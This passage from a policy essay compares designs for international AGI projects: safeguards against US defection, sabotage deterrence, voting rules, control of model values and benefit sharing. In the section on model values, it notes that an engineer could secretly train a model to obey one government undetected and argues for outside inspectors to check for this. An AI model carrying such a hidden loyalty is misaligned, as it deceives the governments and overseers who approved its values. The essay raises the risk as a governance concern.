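A joint project can also improve its members' prospects outside it. If the small founder in the earlier example left with a copy of the weights, its chance of succeeding alone might rise from 1% to 10%. Keeping it in the project would then take a penalty of 0.082V.

### Would the remedies work against the United States?

Proposals for joint projects contain four main safeguards against defection. All of them would restrain a small country better than they would restrain the United States.

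| Safeguard | Against a small member | Against the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in several countries | Strong | Partial: it would still host half of the computing power |
| Kill switches | Strong | Weak once it has copied the weights |
| Control of chip supplies | Strong | Slow, and it could retaliate |
| Staged funding | Moderate | Weak by the time AGI is close |

Forethought proposes putting half of the project's computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. If Japan or the Netherlands seized the computing power on its territory, it would gain only a fraction of the total. The United States would gain half, and American companies have many more chips of their own. The allies could still use their half, however, and if the project had split the key to the stored weights, they could also recover the weights without American help.

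The other leading plan would not give allies this protection. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield expects the clusters to be in the United States, with American agencies running their security. He argues that spreading the work over several countries would cost more and make secrets harder to guard. In one experiment he cites, a small model took about twice as long to train that way. A single site would also make it easier to reassure outsiders that no secret training run was under way. These are good reasons for the United States to want the clusters at home, but an ally that accepted this arrangement would be relying on American goodwill.

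Forethought proposes giving each founding government a kill switch for the data centres, in case the United States takes full control of them after creating AGI. A switch that sends a shutdown signal would be easy to defeat, because whoever controls the building can cut the cable. Licences that expire would work better. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that run only with a digitally signed licence, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* considers giving several parties joint control over risky training runs. If the founders had to renew the licences every week, a host that seized the chips would have only a few days to use them, unless its engineers could remove the lock.

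Even a perfect lock would stop only the project's own chips. If the United States waited until AGI existed, it could copy the weights from a working data centre and run them on private American chips without the lock. The founders could prevent this only by putting the same lock on most advanced chips in America, which no American government is likely to accept.

Giving every founder a kill switch also risks unnecessary shutdowns. If each of nine governments had a 2% chance per year of using its switch by mistake or in a quarrel, the chance of at least one such shutdown would be 17% per year. Requiring any three governments to agree would cut the chance to less than 0.1%, provided their mistakes were independent.

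Forethought also offers a milder version that the United States might find easier to accept. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. The allies could then prevent the United States from using their chips, but not from using its own.

Controlling chip supplies would discourage a member from leaving by reducing its chance of succeeding alone. In the earlier illustration, the United States would stay even without a penalty for leaving if an embargo cut its chance from 70% to below 47%. Chips are easier to withhold than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. But an embargo stops only future deliveries, so it would have to begin long before the United States was ready to leave. Taiwan's chip factories matter most, but Taiwan depends on American protection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*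 says that Taiwan's position complicates its own plan. The United States, whose companies design most AI chips, could threaten its allies with an embargo far more credibly than they could threaten it.

Under staged funding, members pay for one round of development at a time. This limits how much they can lose, and a member that stops paying can expect to miss the next model. But the allies have less left to withhold after each payment, and by the last stage, when the United States would have the most reason to leave, they could withhold almost nothing. If the value of AGI, V, were $10 trillion, the penalty of 0.232V would be $2.3 trillion, or 14 times the $165 billion that the allied founders would contribute in Forethought's plan.

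Data centres abroad are probably the most useful of these safeguards, because they would leave the allies with working models even if the United States defected. The other three are meant to prevent defection and probably couldn't. When the United States cut off Britain in 1946 and Turkey in 2019, neither country possessed a finished product.

### States left outside

Excluded states can also damage a project. According to Belfield, an adversary that could not win the race would have three options: accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten to escalate with measures ranging from sanctions and espionage to military strikes. China has a fourth option, which is to continue with a rival project, because its best models are close enough to the frontier.

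Forethought's plan would divide half of the equity reserved for rule-abiding countries equally and the other half by population, which would give China about 1% of the total equity. If the project had a 90% chance of success, that stake would be worth an expected 0.9% of the value of winning. If China thought it had even a 10% chance of winning by itself, it would need a much better offer, although it could buy more equity as a member.

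In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence might start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, then escalate to missile strikes on data centres. To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build data centres far from cities and perhaps install off-switches under joint control. They also object to AI monopolies, including a consortium modelled on CERN.

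China would probably see an allied project in which the United States held 52% of the equity as an American project. A project that included both countries would still leave out others, such as Russia. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that a nuclear power with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' AI.

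Critics doubt that threats of sabotage would work so well. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford questions whether superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, and whether governments would consider a rival's progress a reason for military action. Governments might also misjudge that progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that China's DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing power than they expected. If spies can miss such a breakthrough, they can also mistake an ordinary data centre for an attempt to build superintelligence and provoke an unnecessary attack.

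*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that sabotage would usually delay a project without stopping it. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. A state that believed its survival depended on superintelligence would accept such delays, so its rivals would have to threaten something worse. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one that keeps going and is sabotaged.

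Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this danger comes from the race itself and would exist whether or not governments adopted their plan. They add that threats can be useful without being certain to work, because a state that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and might avoid the riskiest research. They also argue that governments don't need a precise red line, since the United States has deterred attacks on its power grid without defining exactly what would provoke a response. Their main example of a red line is fully automated AI research, which they expect to take months or years to produce superintelligence.

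The reply is convincing for obvious violations but less so for automated research, which may arrive gradually. METR estimated in November 2026 that most of Anthropic's acceleration already came from AI help, and a rival would struggle to say when that help became a reason to attack.

A joint project therefore faces a difficult choice about how well to protect itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that deterrence by sabotage is stable only if each side can see and disrupt what the other is doing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A joint project could partly solve this by guarding the weights closely against theft but leaving the data centres and their power supply visible. Spreading the sites across countries would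 also make a missile strike more serious, because hitting a data centre in Canada or the Netherlands would be an attack on a NATO member.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a special group to track adversaries and prepare for military threats, theft of the model weights and internal power grabs. In a multinational project, the member governments would need to agree on these plans beforehand. If China threatened a data centre in Japan, for example, the Japanese government might want to pause the work while the others wanted to continue.

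### How the designs compare

| Arrangement | Hardest members to bind | Most tempting defection | What might restrain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly project | United States and China | Secret programme at home | Inspection and fear of a race |
| Allied project | United States | Cutting off the allies | Data centres and weights held abroad |
| Middle-power laboratory | Its largest contributors | Refusing to pay | Low costs and local contracts |
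| Regulatory club | United States and China | Undeclared training run | Early detection |

A monopoly project would be hardest to hold together in its first years, when the United States and China would still have the engineers and chips to restart their own programmes. That capacity would fade if the ban lasted, but as the project advanced, each government would have more to take with it if it left.

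Middle powers have little chance of winning the AI race alone, so they would give up less by staying in a joint laboratory. Their realistic alternative is to buy an American model or download a Chinese one. EFAI's openness allows free-riding, as a climate treaty does, because a government that stopped contributing could still read everything the laboratory published. The temptation to stop contributing is small while the costs are low, but it would grow if members tried to raise the budget to what a frontier model requires.

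Leading countries give up less in a regulatory club than in a joint project, since their companies keep their models and profits. They therefore have less reason to leave, but many chances to cheat. The club would also do less damage if it failed. Each member would still have whatever AI industry it had before, whereas the allies in a failed American-led project might have paid for a model that only the United States could use.

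## Legitimacy: who decides and who benefits

A joint project's legitimacy in making decisions for everyone else depends on whether the people it affects agreed to it or are represented, whether anyone can stop its leaders from abusing their power, and whether outsiders get a fair share of the benefits. A project can keep its secrets and hold its members together without meeting these conditions.

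A project can do well on one aspect of legitimacy and badly on another. The United States lets everyone use GPS for free, but no other country has a vote on how it is run. FIFA gives each of its 211 national associations one vote, yet in 2015 American prosecutors accused several senior football officials of taking bribes for decades. An American AGI project might answer to Congress and the courts but would represent only about 4% of the world's people.

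### Several governments as a check on one another

The case for sharing control is strongest if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might then effectively become a world government. The project's board would choose the AI's values, the AI would soon become superintelligent, and nobody outside would be strong enough to overrule the board. Forethought considers this one of several possibilities, but serious enough to affect who should be in charge.

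A company would be a poor choice to lead the project, because corporate boards weren't designed to control political power. A chief executive with AGI could outwit the board or ignore it. A single government would have more authority, but its leader might use the project to become a dictator. If several governments shared control, the other members could resist a leader who tried this. Forethought adds that each member would insist on safeguards because it feared the others. It also argues that few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, so the median leader of a group is less likely to want this than a leader picked at random.

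If each of nine leaders has a 10% chance of wanting to seize power, and each has one vote, the chance that a majority wants to is about 1 in 1,100. But this assumes that their ambitions are unrelated, and democracies sometimes fail together, as many in Europe did between the world wars. It also assumes equal votes. In Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", the United States could make ordinary decisions alone, so the risk for those decisions would still be 10%.

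Governments also don't always answer to their publics. Even as vice-president, Harry Truman did not know about the atomic bomb project. An international project could be even harder for voters to control, because ministers could blame their partners for unpopular decisions and parliaments might get only one vote on the treaty. Each member could let a parliamentary committee with security clearance question its representatives, as Britain does with its intelligence agencies.

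A monopoly is the greater worry for countries outside the consortium. Nine governments may check one another where their interests differ and still agree to overcharge everyone else for AI, or to refuse to sell it to a country they all dislike. If there were several competing developers, that country could try another supplier. Shared control therefore protects the members' citizens much better than it protects outsiders.

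### The people left out

The nine founding countries in Forethought's plan have about 760 million people, or 9% of the world's population. Forethought admits that this is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and says it is not happy about it. But it argues that a small group may be the only feasible way to get any real international control, when the likely alternative is one country making all the decisions.

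That is a good reason to start small, but it doesn't give the founders authority over the other 91%. The argument also relies on a guess about what Washington would accept. If Washington refuses to give votes even to eight allies, the smaller project isn't feasible either.

Another of Forethought's defences is that moving from one ruler to a hundred million people with a say multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while moving from hundreds of millions to everyone multiplies it only about tenfold. But by this count, adding eight allies to an American project hardly matters, because it only roughly doubles the number. The argument for including them must then rest on their ability to restrain the United States.

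Forethought also fears that worldwide democratic control would make authoritarian rule more likely. It cites a survey in 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. But what people tell a pollster about their own government is weak evidence of how their country would vote on AI. It is also awkward to use their answers as a reason to deny them any say in a project that might end up governing them.

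### What different voting rules protect

| Rule | Who gains most protection | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | Small countries | States with few people outvote the rest |
| Votes by money | The largest contributors | Poor countries have almost no say |
| Votes by population | People in large countries | A few governments dominate |
| Double majority | Both of the groups it counts | Deadlock |

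American power would depend heavily on the voting rule. Among the nine founders, the United States would have 11% of the votes if each country had one, about 45% if votes were weighted by population, and more than half if they were weighted by money.

Giving each country one vote works at CERN, where a member loses little when it is outvoted. In a worldwide AI project, the same rule would give a country of 3.4 million people 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States, and about 60 UN members have fewer people than that.

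Giving countries votes in proportion to their financial contributions persuades rich countries to join. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that relied partly on language models, finds that this also makes it easier to exploit weaker members and may reduce compliance. Amending the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement requires 85% of the votes, and only the United States has enough to block an amendment alone. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, had the opposite problem. Its members did not adopt weighted voting, and the United States stayed out.

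Allocating votes by population treats people more equally, but governments would cast those votes, including unelected ones. Forethought points out that AGI might let a country increase its population very quickly, either with digital citizens or with artificial wombs and robot carers, and so gain control of the project. Fixing each country's share of the votes in advance would prevent this, but the shares could eventually become very unfair.

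Most EU laws need a double majority, meaning the support of 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. At least four states must vote against a law to block it, so three large countries can't do so alone. If the nine founders adopted the same rules, the United States could not pass a decision alone and would need three allies to block one. This would be real power-sharing, though Washington would probably reject it.

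The voting system of the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects in developing countries, counts both countries and their financial contributions. The original system followed the World Bank's, which gave countries votes according to their share of the bank's capital. Developing countries' demands for more democratic decisions led to a new system in 1994 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 15–19 December 2025*, 2025). If members can't reach a consensus, a proposal now needs support from 60% of the participating countries and from countries that have made 60% of all contributions, according to the rules reprinted by GEF (2024).

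Forethought's rule for major decisions is similar, but alongside the weighted vote it counts only the founders' consent. If 80 more countries joined, the founders could still make every major decision alone, as long as they held enough equity. The environment fund's rule would require at least 54 of the 89 members to agree, which would protect latecomers much better but make decisions slower.

### Who decides a model's values

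Developers train models to follow a written set of values, and whoever writes it influences every product that uses the model. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* warns that countries relying on American or Chinese models also import the values that developers build in when they choose training material and decide which behaviour to reward. A joint project would pass on its values to its customers in the same way.

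Under Forethought's treaty, the limits on a model's values would need two thirds of the votes. One such limit would stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Everything within the limits would need only a simple majority, which the United States would have. The company that trained the model would probably write the first draft, and most governments would lack the expertise to change much of it.

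The public could take part directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. A consortium could repeat this in many countries, but people who disagree about religion or free speech would not produce one consistent set of values.

Members of a consortium may not need to agree on every rule for how their model behaves. They could agree on a short list of prohibitions, such as a ban on helping anyone stage a coup, and let each country adapt the rest to its own laws and customs. But some governments would use this freedom to make the model hide their crimes from their own citizens. Prohibiting that would be worthwhile, even if the project lost some customers as a result.

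Voting on a document also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. An engineer could secretly train the model to obey one government, and current tests might not reveal it. Outsiders would need their own inspectors to confirm that the model has the values the members approved.

### Sharing the results

Hausenloy and colleagues note that a scientific discovery costs little or nothing to share with one more country, but their monopoly project, MAGIC, would share its benefits only among countries that had signed the treaty, to encourage others to sign. If MAGIC discovered a cancer treatment, patients elsewhere would go without it because their governments had not signed. Members could instead give medicines to everyone and keep the profits and the use of general-purpose models for themselves, which would preserve much of the incentive to sign.

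Cheap access to a model helps only people who can use it. Ho and colleagues list poor internet connections, a lack of computing power and a shortage of trained people among the obstacles. Releasing the weights openly would make access permanent, but the project could no longer attach conditions to it.

The *Blueprint* leaves the founding members to choose between licences, a central service and open release. It argues that members with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold technology from everyone else. That depends on whether disagreement among members leads to sharing or withholding. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom, where a single member could block an exception, so disagreement kept the restrictions in place. Forethought's plan would similarly favour withholding,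 because releasing a model's weights would need two thirds of the votes.

Forethought's plan reserves 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, half in equal shares and half by population. Suppose that the project pays out $1 trillion in profits in one year, that the founders take nothing from the reserve, and that the other 184 members of the UN all qualify. They have about 7.44 billion people. Each country would get $272 million, plus $6.72 for each inhabitant:

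| | Fiji | India |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.93 million | 1,460 million |
| Equal payment | $272 million | $272 million |
| Payment by population | $6 million | $9,811 million |
| Total | $278 million | $10,083 million |
| Per person | $299 | $6.91 |

Fiji would get 43 times as much per person as India, although Fijians are richer on average. Dividing the whole reserve by population instead would give everyone $13.44. Under the plan, the United States would get $520 billion, or about $1,500 per American, but it would also have paid for most of the project. Whether this is fair depends partly on what AGI does to other countries' economies. India's technology industry earns more than $250 billion a year, so a payment of $10 billion would cover only a small part of the loss if AGI took over most of the industry's work.

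The money would also go to governments. Equatorial Guinea earned billions of dollars from oil while much of its population stayed poor. The project could pay people directly or insist on public accounts, but some governments would call that interference.

Most countries would lose nothing today by agreeing to stop frontier training, since they could not do it anyway. Fiji, for example, would receive $278 million for giving up a right it can't use, while China would receive about 1% of the equity for giving up a leading AI industry. Countries that refused would also lose all AI-related trade, so those that agreed would be doing so partly under threat.

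The consortium's members alone would decide who was in good standing, which would let them punish a country for unrelated reasons. An independent tribunal would be fairer. No outsider could force a project with superintelligence to keep its promise to respect other countries' sovereignty. The promise would be more credible if the models refused to help break it and other countries could verify that they would refuse.

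### Bostrom's alternative

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to private companies and letting people around the world buy shares in them. The companies would follow rules set by their host government, probably the United States. Foreign governments could invest too, including rivals such as China, with each country perhaps limited to 20%. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose punitive taxes. Data centres abroad and shared kill switches could make that promise harder to break.

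Bostrom objects that a joint state project would need enormous public funding, take a long time to negotiate, and might be too slow to compete. It would also be hard to secure because its staff would come from many countries. He argues that his company-based model could start immediately because companies, investors and property law already exist. Rich and powerful shareholders would have a personal reason to protect a company from seizure. A risky project would need approval from both the company and its government, whereas a national project would answer only to the government.

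He also argues that wide shareholding would be fairer than nationalisation, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). An American national project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, while he estimates that worldwide share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92. But the same formula gives 0.91 for a project owned equally by the citizens of the nine founding countries, so this argument doesn't favour private shares over an allied project.

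The main objection is that richer people would have more votes. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and most people could not afford enough shares to matter. Bostrom accepts this but thinks poor people would have even less influence under the realistic alternatives. Governments and charities could also buy shares on their behalf.

Wide ownership does not guarantee wide control. Bostrom suggests, for illustration, that some shares might carry one vote each and others 1,000. If only 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes, their owners would have 91% of the votes. He would ideally spread both profits and votes widely, but a company's founders are unlikely to volunteer for that. Critics say his model would reward the founders and early investors who helped create the danger. Governments could tax the largest gains without abandoning the model.

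Foreign shareholders would also remain subject to the host government. The US Constitution gives them some protection by requiring compensation when the government takes private property, whereas Congress can override a treaty by passing a new law. But compensation would not restore their influence over AGI. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022, and China would consider that before investing heavily. Owning shares in Anthropic also would not have given a foreign customer access to its models during the export restrictions of June 2026.

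Bostrom concedes that a partnership between governments might seem more legitimate than a foreign company, and that the company's taxes would go mainly to its host country. He presents his model as a temporary arrangement for the period before superintelligence. The model is easier to start than a joint project, but it gives other countries less protection against the United States than Forethought's rules would if the US government accepted them.

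### What a regulatory club can offer

A regulatory club does not change who owns AI companies, so it can admit many more states without giving them access to model weights. The September 2026 appeal for international oversight won support from more than 20 countries within days. The International Atomic Energy Agency has about 180 members, but a board of 35 makes many of its important decisions.

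| Arrangement | Who has a say | Who could restrain its leaders | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly project | In principle, every state that joins | Other members | Signatories |
| Allied project | Mainly the United States, then its allies | Founders, on major decisions | Investors, and countries in good standing |
| European laboratory (EFAI) | Seven governments at first | Members, and competing developers | Everyone who can use its published work |
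| Open global investment | Shareholders and the host government | The company and the government, by refusing consent | Shareholders and the host country |
| Regulatory club | Every member state | Courts and national regulators | People whom the rules protect |

A club would also be less dangerous in the wrong hands. Corrupt inspectors could ignore violations or harass a company, but they would not control a superintelligence.

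A club's weakness is that it does little to spread wealth. Ho and colleagues mark all four of their rule-making functions "no" for spreading beneficial technology. Common standards might help indirectly, because companies may hesitate to sell AI to countries with unsuitable rules. To do more, a club could charge large developers a fee and spend it on computing power and training for poorer members.

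Broad membership is worth little if the countries that develop frontier AI stay out. A consortium could adapt the environment fund's rule and require each decision to have the support of 60% of its members and of countries with 60% of the world's AI compute. The United States has about three quarters of that compute, so it could veto any decision. The other members would lose little by accepting this, because the United States can already block effective rules by refusing to join, and the membership threshold would prevent it from writing the rules alone.
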